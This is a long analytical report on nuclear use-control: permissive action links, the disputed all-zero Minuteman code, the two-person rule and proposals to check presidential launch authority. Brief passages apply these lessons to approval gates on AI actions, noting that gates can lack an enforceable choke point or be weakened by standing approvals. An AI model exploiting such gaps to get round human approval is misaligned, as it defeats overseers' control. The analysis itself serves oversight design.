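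Most thieves would try to wire around the lock rather than guess the code. This was feasible with the earliest PALs, which engineers had simply attached to the weapon's electrical system. Designers responded by disguising the switch so that nobody could tell what it did without the manual, and then by burying it deep inside the weapon. Finally, they wrapped the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Piercing the skin damages the weapon beyond use. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on this approach in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it could succeed.

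Outsiders cannot test how well permissive action links work, so they have to trust what others say about them. Stein and Feaver wrote in 1987 that even a person with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller had told Congress in 1976 that a sophisticated enemy might defeat the protective devices over time, and that this was why troops also had the means to destroy their weapons. The two statements may describe different generations of lock.

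Bellovin also infers from the published work on weapon safety the principle that the secret needed to open the lock is not in the device. An attacker could take the lock apart, learn everything about its construction, and still not know how to open it. Cryptographers require the same of a good cipher, which must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything but the key.

Bellovin acknowledges that he is guessing about how a lock can recognize a code it does not contain. He suspects that early PALs used rotating switches, like the wheels of a Second World War cipher machine, that carried current only when all of them were in the right position. Newer ones may use the code to decrypt a signal or a piece of software that the weapon needs. He also considered whether the code unscrambles the timing of the detonators, but found no published evidence for it.

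The first PAL switch was noisy, and Sandia worried that the sound might give away the code. Stevens writes that the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service, spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer in the same division as the switch's inventor, kept experimenting and found a way to do it. Sandia then set up teams, called "blackhatters", to break its locks before anyone else did. Stevens concludes from Kane's success that deep knowledge of small switches may have mattered more than independence from the people who designed them.

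Stevens also doubts that anyone can put a useful number on the risk of misuse. For accidents, the designers worked to a limit of one nuclear detonation in a million exposures, but they had no such figure for deliberate misuse because that risk depends on who is trying and what they know. The same doubt applies to any calculation of how much safety an extra approver adds.

### PALs, use-control systems and safety devices

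A PAL is a lock that is part of the weapon, while a use-control system is a lock on the missile, the aircraft or the launch equipment. Blair's criticism of the all-zero code on the Minuteman led many readers to think that the warheads had no working lock. Bellovin replied in a 2004 post that Blair had mixed up the two devices. Sandia's engineers, however, apply the term "use control" to the whole field, including PALs. People also confuse both kinds of lock with the devices that prevent accidents.

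| Device | Where it is | What it guards against | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Inside the weapon | Someone who has the weapon but no permission to use it | A secret code |
| Use-control system | On the missile, aircraft or launch equipment | A crew that launches or drops a weapon without an order | A secret code |
| Safety device | In the weapon's arming circuits | Fire, a crash or an electrical fault | A distinctive signal from the crew, and the motions of a real delivery |

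If someone takes a warhead off its missile, the PAL goes with the warhead, but the use-control system stays with the missile and no longer protects anything. By contrast, according to Bellovin's 1999 account, ground crews unlocked the PALs on an alert B-1 bomber's weapons before take-off, so the PALs no longer restrained the aircrew. A separate coded switch kept the crew from using the weapons until an order arrived. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes the American system as a whole for concentrating on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized anything and giving less protection afterwards.

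Safety devices differ from both because they protect against accidents, not deliberate misuse. Modern American weapons require a 24-bit signal that a fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. Bellovin notes in his slides that the pattern is not classified. Publishing it would not make an accidental detonation more likely, but publishing a PAL code would make the lock worthless.

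One switch can't serve well as both a safety switch and a PAL switch, because the two need opposite timing. A safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. A PAL switch should close as soon as is practical after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two separate, both in the hardware and in its own organization.

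Stevens describes a case in which the safety signal was hard to time. The F-4 aircraft that stood alert in Europe with the B61-5 bomb had no equipment for sending the signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practical moment. The Air Force preferred to bypass the safety device when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood alert without one of their two protections against an accidental nuclear explosion.

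### One path that can be blocked

Bellovin advises his fellow security specialists to "find the One True Mandatory Path" and block it. In a nuclear weapon, that path is the flow of electricity to the detonators. Without it the weapon cannot explode properly, whether the person trying to set it off is a terrorist, an allied pilot or a panicking lieutenant. The designer of a PAL can therefore concentrate on blocking the electricity, without having to consider what each of these people might do, as the sentry on the German airfield did.

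The advice works only if every weapon of a given type needs the same path, since otherwise a lock that works on one will be useless on the next. There must also be no way around the block. Bellovin points out that a simple block relies heavily on the barrier around it, since anyone who got through the skin without triggering the barrier could bypass both the PAL and the sensors. The barrier reacts to X-rays because a thief might use them to look inside, but X-rays are also a possible defence against an incoming warhead. If the barrier is too sensitive, an enemy could use X-rays to trigger it and disarm the weapon.

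A nuclear detonation must follow a path set by the weapon's physics, so the designers only had to find that path. Software rarely has such a path, and proposals to require approvers for an AI system's actions must address the difficult question of whether those actions pass through any point where approval could be enforced.

### Why the military objected and what won it over

According to Bellovin, the officers who would have to work with the locks feared that they would make weapons less reliable, and resented the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted. They also objected to Sandia's name for the device, "Prescribed Action Link", and insisted on "Permissive" instead. Bellovin says senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took his order as an insult. He thinks they misread the order, which he says was about allies and captured bases. But Wiesner had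 written of unauthorized use by "our own" forces, so the generals had some grounds for their reading.

Wiesner thought the hardware was too simple to cause reliability problems. He admitted that a weapon would be useless if the number did not arrive from headquarters, but he considered this a communication and management problem. He argued that the system, in its simplest form, should work wherever a "go" code could get through. This is a strong argument for units that may fire only on orders, since the number can come with the order. It fails for a commander with pre-delegated authority, who may lose contact with the capital before the number arrives. Wiesner answered that headquarters could release the number to the American officer who had custody of the weapon in the field, which would restore both the earlier readiness and the earlier risk. The Air Force later went much further by setting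 its code to all zeros.

The batteries and chargers for the code-entry units proved unreliable. Two engineers whom Sandia sent to Europe helped the troops sort out the problems, and Stevens credits them with defusing some of the "extreme resentment" they met there.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could be expected to make the weapons both safer and readier. Congress wanted PALs for the sake of "never", and the military changed its mind when it saw that they might also serve "always". NATO expected to need short-range nuclear weapons against a Soviet armoured attack on West Germany. To be of use, the weapons had to be near the border, where the enemy might capture them in the first hours of a war and fire them back. Without locks, a commander had to choose between keeping his weapons in the rear, where they were safer but would reach the battle late, and moving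 them up at the risk of capture. With locks, he could move them up and lose only the weapons if the enemy overran them. In a crisis he could also scatter them, so that a surprise attack would not destroy them all at once.

The value of this arrangement depends on how strong the lock is. As Wiesner had said, the equipment of 1962 could not fully protect a captured weapon. One early Sandia design would have given only two to four hours of delay against an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. That might be enough to stop enemy troops from using a captured weapon in the same battle, but they could still take it home and work on it there.

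Moving weapons forward because they have locks is also a case of the overcompensation that Sagan warned about. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse, but the army then put the weapons where they were most likely to fall into the wrong hands. The desperate junior officer in Bellovin's example could no longer fire on his own, but a forward commander who was about to lose his weapons would have pressed headquarters for the codes early. Once he had them, the PALs would no longer have restrained him or his men.

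## How the need for readiness weakened the locks

Unlike commanders who had to ask headquarters for their codes, Minuteman crews in the United States seem for years to have had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. This claim comes from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, and the Air Force has denied it.

### The code of eight zeros

In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential to preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair then told him that Strategic Air Command had set them all to 00000000. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and wanted to know who had authorized it. By Blair's account, the launch checklist had crews confirm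 that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero, and the zeros stayed until 1977. Blair thought the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order.

About ten years later, after press reports in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. In a reply that became public in January 2014, the Pentagon said that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, the Pentagon added that enabling a missile and launching it are separate processes and that the launch centres do not store the codes.

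Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. The June 1973 revision of the crews' technical manual shows an enabling panel with eight thumbwheels and gives all zeros as their normal setting. The launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch on this panel but includes no step for dialling anything in. The March 1978 manual adds a step in which the crew enters an unlock code. Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, now declassified, which describes a plan to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". After that, the code would reach a crew only as part of a launch order.

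It seems well established that before 1977 a Minuteman crew had everything it needed in its capsule to enable its missiles. It is a little less certain that the thumbwheels stayed at zero during a launch. The manual gives zeros as the setting "under normal conditions", and the evidence that they stayed there is Blair's memory and the missing step in the checklist. The Pentagon's denial could be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the next panel, so the code that went to the missile may have been a different one, stored in the equipment, while the thumbwheels did nothing. Neither side offers this explanation, but it would reconcile their accounts, and the crew could still have launched just as easily.

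When and why the zeros began is much less clear. Blair was a launch officer only from 1972 to 1974, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, so he can't vouch first-hand for the 1960s. The press reports dated the zeros from 1962, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for the missile until it had a feasibility study. It is therefore doubtful that there was any lock to set to zero in the first year. Blair cites no document for the command's decision or its motive. We know of McNamara's surprise only through Blair, and it is evidence of what McNamara believed almost 36 years after he left office.

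Bellovin's correction is that the device was a use-control system on the missile, not a PAL inside the warhead. Blair (2014) agrees in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, that the code unlocked the missile. But the warhead would not have needed a code after an unauthorized launch, because its sensors would have registered a normal flight and allowed it to detonate. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the zeros, because he knew how much the Pentagon worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a legitimate launch. He thinks Blair was right about the danger and the Pentagon was wrong.

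### What a known code takes away

An unauthorized launch requires people who are willing to carry it out and a way past the lock. If *q* is the chance that there are such people and *c* is the chance that they get past the lock, the overall chance is *q* × *c*. When the code is eight digits and secret, the chance of guessing it in one try is one in a hundred million. If everyone knows the code, *c* is 1 and the overall chance is simply *q*, which depends mainly on the two-person rule.

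Blair writes that crews had been breaking that rule all along by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force deliberately ignored it. An officer who knew the spoon-and-string trick might have been able to cast his crew's launch vote alone while his partner slept.

He would still have had to deal with the other crews in the squadron. The Air Force says that one crew cannot launch by itself, but Blair describes an exception. A single crew's vote will launch all fifty missiles in the squadron once a timer of at least thirty minutes runs out, unless another surviving crew vetoes it. This serves the "always" demand by letting a sole surviving launch centre fire the missiles if an attack has destroyed the other four. In peacetime, it means that a rogue crew's launch would go ahead unless another crew noticed the vote and cancelled it. Four crews on alert would probably notice in half an hour, but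 if Blair is right, the squadron has less protection than a strict requirement for two votes would give.

The known code also removed a protection that the two-person rule can't replace. Terrorists who captured a launch centre would have enough people to turn both keys, but they would not know a code kept somewhere else. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair warned it about this danger, and he described it in a 1977 article with Garry Brewer.

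In 2004 Blair implied that his campaign had led to the change, and Bellovin also credits him with it. Strategic Air Command's own history instead attributes it to Rivet Save, a programme meant to save money by reducing the number of launch officers, by a third according to Nuclear Companion. Those who remained would go on alert more often, so the Air Force allowed one officer to nap during a shift. That left one waking officer in a capsule with the means to launch, so Strategic Air Command removed the code. The National Park Service dates the new 24-hour shifts to July 1977, which fits this account. Rivet Save is the likelier explanation, because planning new panels for the launch centres of a thousand missiles must have begun before Blair's article appeared, though his earlier letters may have helped.

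### Thirty-five years of installing locks

Wiesner had told Kennedy that all the weapons sent to NATO commands could have locks by August 1964. Some had them by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. The Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission.

The work then fell far behind. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, and the secretary of defense learned that many of the short-range weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. This account comes from a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, so the date depends on his recollection alone. Installation was not complete until 1976, and even then many of the locks were old. Stein and Feaver found that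 in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Both dates can be right if "complete" in 1976 meant that every weapon had a lock of some kind. The mechanical locks were on weapons such as artillery shells and demolition charges, which troops would have taken closest to the enemy, so some of the weapons most likely to be captured had the weakest locks.

The Navy resisted coded locks the longest. It had better reasons than the Air Force, since a submarine at sea is hard to capture, carries no foreign crew and can't count on receiving a code. It relied instead on a launch procedure that needed several keys and the participation of much of the crew. In 1992 a committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed safeguards against unauthorized use and considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney had asked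 the committee to examine both demands of the always/never dilemma together, under the label "assure/assure-against", according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, worked only from a heavily redacted version of the report.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) set 1997 as the deadline for putting coded devices on all American nuclear weapons, including those on submarines. It also recommended better locks for the Minuteman III and the B-52. NTI concludes from secondary sources that the Navy finished in 1996 or 1997, several years after the Cold War ended. By then the Navy was much less likely to need its missiles at short notice, so its acceptance of the locks is weak evidence of what it would have accepted in 1975.

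### Trusting people instead

Britain declined to install such locks. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, a chief scientific adviser to the government, urged the defence secretary to put PALs on British weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it would be offensive to suggest that its senior officers might defy clear orders. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported this from the official papers in 2007 and also found that, until the late 1990s, Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's. British missile submarines still have no PALs, so the officers aboard can launch without a code from London. This serves the "always" demand well, particularly if an attack destroys the government. Preventing an unauthorised launch depends on the selection of the officers and on the need for several of them to cooperate.

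The Soviet Union also relied on people, but it trusted them less. According to Podvig (2025), Soviet commanders initially controlled nuclear weapons through custody and the ordinary chain of command. An order had to include an authorization code, which the unit checked against one the General Staff had sent in advance, but nothing in the weapon blocked its use. When American officials offered to share PAL technology in 1971, the Soviets were not interested. Reed summarizes their method as "people watching people who watched still other people", which makes two layers of overseers. Overseers who are watched are harder to corrupt than two officers alone in a capsule, but the method is slow and requires a great deal of manpower.

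The Soviet leadership later adopted locks as well. By 1991 all its long-range missiles, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that only codes from the leadership could release, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). The missiles also carried explosives that could destroy them if they were launched by mistake, which American missiles carried only on test flights. That August a group of officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Anyone with the codes could release the locks, so the locks offered little protection if the plotters obtained the codes. Blair told the newspaper that three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much depended on these commanders.

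### How the United States measures readiness

US Strategic Command, which took over responsibility for nuclear forces from Strategic Air Command, has a formal measure of positive control. The Nautilus Institute obtained the command's 2020 instruction on the subject under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director analyses it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026). The instruction defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed." Timing starts when headquarters transmits the message and ends when the weapon is released. The crew has to receive, decode and authenticate the message and enter any PAL code within a time limit.

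The armed services estimate this probability from tests. Where possible, a test flight of a missile begins with a practice launch order. Twice a year, Minuteman crews go through a whole launch, including the key turn, and stop just before firing. The Air Force also launches one missile a year by signal from an aircraft, and it checks the radio link between the aircraft and the silos. The command grades the link satisfactory if it works 99% of the time and unacceptable if it works less than 96% of the time.

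But Strategic Command does not combine the crews' reliability with that of the weapons. In an example Hayes invented, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85% of the time, so the whole sequence succeeds only 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85). Planners who looked only at the missile would overestimate the chance of success. Each service also chooses its own method of calculation, subject to the command's approval, so the results may not be comparable. The government keeps the actual figures secret, and Hayes concludes that the overall probability is unknown.

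He also cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that no single figure could describe how well the command network would work in a war. Contact would come and go by the minute as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. This weakens Hayes's complaint about the missing calculation, because if Carter was right, multiplying the two numbers would give a more complete estimate but hardly a more trustworthy one. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, and that he couldn't really explain why. His record is good evidence of how the network performs in peacetime, but Carter's argument was about war.

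In this measure, a lock is only one more step that can go wrong or take too long, and a crew would not score higher for having a lock that could stop a thief. A U.S. Air Force instruction does provide for studies of unauthorized launch and a programme to reduce the threats they identify, and Blair writes that experts rate every lock by how long it would take to get around. Rating the hardware alone would not reveal that everyone knew the code, but a study of how a crew might launch without orders should.

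### Why people open a gate in advance

The Minuteman episode fits a more general tendency. People who are judged on whether they can act quickly, and who also control a safeguard that might stop them, have a reason to disable it in advance. Launch crews faced regular evaluations and surprise readiness inspections. A crew that fumbled a code would have failed immediately in front of an inspector, while a code that everyone knew did no visible harm day to day.

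Bombers were a second, milder case. Blair writes that when crews loaded bombs for alert duty, they set the PALs to zero and relied on the coded switch in the aircraft. A lock therefore remained, but the protection inside each bomb ended when the bomb went on alert, which is when a rogue crew could have used it.

Heavy testing can also teach people merely to pass the test. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 investigators found 34 missile officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and that the Air Force eventually decertified 92. The cheating did not involve the locks, but it suggests that high scores in a heavily tested force may be weaker evidence of readiness than they seem.

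An approval gate for an AI system could be weakened in the same way. Officials judged on speed might give standing approval for whole classes of action, or leave their credentials with an assistant. Their superiors might be unaware of this, as McNamara apparently was, because the gate would still formally exist.

The best evidence against the general claim that readiness weakens locks is that Strategic Air Command strengthened its own while readiness was still its main business and the Cold War had more than a decade to run. It paid for new panels in 1977, took the code out of the capsules, and is not publicly known to have put it back. It did this to save on crews, but it could have saved on them by letting one officer sleep and leaving the code where it was, so it must have taken the risk of a lone officer seriously.

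The new arrangement also barely reduced readiness, because the code came with the launch order, as Wiesner had proposed for the weapons in Europe. The only new dangers were a garbled code and a mistake in dialling it. This suggests that people open a lock early more from fear that the key will be missing when they need it than from concern for readiness itself.

In the 1990s, Blair writes, a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers might be able to take over a radio transmitter that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy revised its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. Submarine crews have time to check an order while their location is hidden. The Air Force did not make the same change for its Minuteman crews, because an enemy strike could destroy their missiles while they waited for confirmation.

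## Why no second person has to approve a president's launch order

The two-person rule covers everyone in the American nuclear force except the president, who has sole authority to order the use of one weapon or all of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing paper for members of Congress, the president does not need military advisers or Congress to agree. The advisers may give their views if asked, and must then transmit the order and carry it out.

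### How one person came to hold the power

Sole authority began as a restraint on nuclear use. *All the King's Weapons*, a study by Knight-Boyle that the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2025, traces it to the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Truman had played little part in the orders for the first two bombs. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the directive, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference." On 10 August 1945 Marshall wrote on a memo about the next bomb that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

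In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks then, so anyone who had one could use it. That September the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons.

For a few years the British government was a second approver for American use of atomic weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither country could use them against anyone else without the other's consent. The agreement ended with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked in 1950 for a written promise of consultation, Truman would say only that he wished to keep him informed. In 1958 Eisenhower accepted a procedure for joint decisions on nuclear weapons in Britain, but only as circumstances allowed, and in 1962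 the United States and Britain told NATO that they intended to consult their allies "if time permits." American presidents were willing to consult when there was time, but not to wait for consent, so the need for speed can't be the whole reason they have guarded this power. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that he had it because of history.

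### From advice to a launch order

Feaver distinguishes orders that begin when the military wakes the president, because it has detected an attack, from orders that begin when the president wakes the military. Either way, the president would normally talk to advisers on a secure line while the head of Strategic Command described the options. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. The president may take advice from all of them or from nobody. Blair says the secretary of defense has no role in confirming the order, though many people believe he must confirm it.

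The president then chooses from a list of plans that military planners have prepared and lawyers have reviewed. The list is short because President Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry. A president who wants something else can ask for a new plan, but Blair thinks preparing one could take hours or days.

An officer in the Pentagon's command centre then authenticates the president by asking for the right answer from a code card, which officials call the "biscuit". The launch message that follows is about 150 characters long. It includes the codes that unlock the weapons and another code that the crews check against one in their safes. Blair estimated in 2018 that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

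Under the American procedure, the command centre and the crews each authenticate a launch order, which means they check who gave it. Neither step requires a second person to approve the order, which would mean judging that it should be carried out.

These checks authenticate less than they seem to. The code card proves only that the caller has the card. Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later found it in the trash. The crews' check proves only that the message came from a command centre, since the centres hold the launch codes and the president does not. As in the 1973 alert, the crews can only assume that the president gave the order. Neither check tests whether the order is lawful or wise.

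### The case for a single decision-maker

A missile can reach the United States from the other side of the world in 30 minutes, and from a nearby submarine in 15. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning and send the order, which may leave the president about six minutes to decide. Any second approver would have to be reached, briefed and persuaded within those six minutes. An enemy who knew that a launch required the approval of two particular people could prevent it by killing either one, and might be more tempted to strike first.

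A single decision-maker is vulnerable too, which is why Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders code-named Furtherance went further. Until Johnson revised them in 1968, they provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Requiring a second person's approval would give planners more reason to write such orders, because losing either person could prevent a launch.

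The political argument against requiring a second approver is that the secretary of defense, unlike the president, is not elected, and that letting a general block an order would weaken the civilian control that Truman wanted. Having one decision-maker also means that crews never have to choose between conflicting instructions.

Defenders of the system add that the president would not act alone in practice. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, officers would ask why, bring in senior advisers and refuse an unlawful order. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, was equally confident that a president could not start a nuclear war on a whim. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a president would need many people's cooperation, and that their questions would slow the process.

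### The case against it

The argument from speed applies only when missiles are on their way or about to be launched. Civilian control requires civilians to make the decision, but two elected leaders, or Congress, would meet that requirement as well. Neither argument therefore gives much support to sole authority over an unprovoked first strike, where the president has time and other civilians are available.

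Relying on one person is dangerous because that person may be mistaken, ill or malicious. Knight-Boyle mentions Kennedy's strong pain medication, Nixon's heavy drinking before he resigned, and Reagan's Alzheimer's disease, which was diagnosed five years after he left office. None of this proves that any of them was unfit to decide on a particular day, but nobody in the launch procedure is responsible for checking whether the president is fit.

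A false alarm makes the problem worse, because the procedure pushes the president toward a launch. Blair says that Strategic Command's briefing may last as little as 30 seconds. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that the military had built a system that drove presidents toward launch under attack. Officers call this pressure "jamming". Blair thinks it is harder to manage now than in the Cold War, when even the worst false alarms never reached the president. More countries test missiles today, and officers have notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times.

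A second approver might not help much in a false alarm. Brzezinski told Blair that during the 1979 false alarm he worried most about how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and required an immediate response. He would have been an obvious choice as second approver, and he already believed the warning. A few more minutes would have helped more, since the next call told him the alarm was false.

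### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. Authentication confirms that an order came from the president, but not that the president is sane. The Air Force removed Hering from training and later discharged him, on the view that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. It had a serious reason for this position, because if each crew judged the president's sanity for itself, adversaries could not be sure that the missiles would be launched. But if crews may not question the president's sanity, someone above them has to, and no rule gave anyone that duty.

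In 1974, as the Watergate scandal threatened Nixon's presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the president. Blair thinks this may have been prudent but calls it legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent. The evidence comes from later accounts, and officers never had to decide whether to obey him. If the accounts are right, Schlesinger secretly added a second approver because the official procedure had none.

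General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar after a crowd attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if an order came from President Trump, and he reassured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. He later described his role more narrowly than the press had. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes a memo he sent to Congress that September, in which he said he was part of the "chain of communication". On that reading, Milley was asking the officers to follow procedure, whereas Schlesinger was asking for a veto, since a chairman can advise but cannot block an order.

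Senior officers have no formal veto over a launch, as the International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* explains, though many people still assume that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could stop one. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that General Dan Caine, the chairman at the time, had kept Trump from using the nuclear codes. The article reports that nobody has corroborated this and that the White House called it false.

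The remaining check is an officer's duty to disobey an unlawful order. Kehler and another head of Strategic Command cited it publicly in 2017 to reassure people, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would work:

- The Pentagon's command centre normally sends the order straight to the crews. Strategic Command receives it at the same moment, and Blair thinks a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.
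- Military lawyers have already certified the prepared plans as lawful in certain circumstances, so an officer would have to object to a plan that his own service had cleared.
- The duty covers illegal orders, not terrible ones. An officer who refuses an order that a court later finds lawful can face years in prison, or death in wartime.

Kehler answered that he couldn't imagine officers carrying out an illegal order without question, though he said it was theoretically possible. Kehler and Blair disagree mostly about how a few officers would behave in a situation that has never happened. Weaver's view is probably the most useful because he agrees in part with each of them. He is not very worried that a president will suddenly go mad in peacetime, but he says there isn't much protection against one who is "erratic in a war", when far more orders are arguably lawful.

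### A second approver for first use

Past reforms aimed to prevent accidents and launches by rogue commanders. In *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, Dumbacher writes that current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. They differ over who should join the president in the decision and what that person should judge.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, proposed in 2017 that the secretary of defense certify that a first-use order really came from the president, and that the attorney general certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply while the country was under enemy attack. The secretary would be adding another check that the order was authentic, which Blair welcomed because an intruder in the network might forge a president's order. Only the attorney general would be approving the order, and only on legal grounds. Blair warned that this approval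 would be a rubber stamp unless lawyers settled firm guidelines in advance. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would instead have the secretary of defense certify both points to Congress.

Knight-Boyle objects that a certificate amounts to a veto by an unelected official, which may be unconstitutional, and that someone the president appointed is a poor check on the president. These objections weaken each other, because an appointee who always agrees is hardly taking power from the president. She also notes that the second official might be dead, out of reach or unwilling when the country was under attack. That is a serious objection to requiring a second approver for retaliation, but Betts and Waxman had already exempted retaliation.

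Suppose, using invented numbers, that each official has a 70% chance of answering a call within six minutes and a 10% chance of endorsing a reckless order, independently of the others.

| Whose agreement the president needs | No approval in six minutes because someone can't be reached | Reckless order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 30% | 10% |
| Two named officials, both | 51% | 1% |
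| Any one of five officials | 0.2% | 41% |

During an attack, requiring approval from two named officials would be disastrous, because a proper response would fail half the time. A list of five would nearly always produce an answer, but a president could go down the list until someone agreed. For a first strike, the president can wait an hour or a day, so the problem of reaching people mostly disappears and the strictest rule does little harm. The real figures are probably worse than the invented ones, because officials who fail to join a call often fail together, as Blair's account suggests, and a president chooses his cabinet. *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also questions whether an officer's refusal would stop a president who was ready to fire and replace anyone in the way. The same doubt applies to a secretary of defense.

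Congress is harder to replace. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would allow a first strike only if a declaration of war expressly authorized it. Blair thought this might prevent a president from acting if North Korea were clearly about to attack, and that approval could come too late. He also noted that once Congress had agreed, the president could still make a terrible decision alone weeks later. The Los Angeles Times contributor suggested a lighter requirement, that the president consult congressional leaders first unless war had been declared or a nuclear attack was truly imminent.

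Any of these rules needs a line between first use and retaliation, and the Markey-Lieu bill shows how awkward it is to draw one. Under the definition quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. The bill would therefore involve two more people in retaliation, but they would only confirm the attack and would have no power to approve or reject the response. Read literally, the definition would also make it illegal to launch under attack without Congress's consent, because the enemy's warheads would not yet have landed. People who fear a false alarm may welcome this, but it would end a policy that planners have relied on for decades.

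A rule requiring a second person to approve a president's first launch order would not necessarily cover later orders. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner 2020) describes a president who orders a limited strike and, fearing a loss of contact, also approves several follow-up strikes. The president could even release a universal unlock code that would let every land-based missile crew and submarine crew fire all its weapons. Later strikes would then need no further authentication or approval. If the president changed his mind, changing the codes could take a day at a missile base and weeks on some submarines. Anyone writing a rule that requires several approvers for first use would have to decide whether their consent to a strike also covers releasing the codes.

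### More time to retaliate

For retaliation, the more promising reforms give the president time. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once headed North American air defence, proposed an option he calls "decide under attack". He wanted to avoid two disasters: a president who doubts a real attack and does nothing, and one who believes a false warning and fires missiles that nobody can recall. The president could instead order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the response. If the attack killed the president, it would go ahead.

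The option protects "always" because the president's delayed order is carried out unless the president cancels it. Winnefeld accepts the risk that the president might give the order after a false warning, then die or lose all communications before cancelling it. He considers that combination extremely unlikely, and it does seem much less likely than a frightened mistake made in six minutes. The drawback is that most land-based missiles would not survive a real attack. Winnefeld would keep them available for immediate launch when the president was certain, so the president could still fire them on a convincing false warning.

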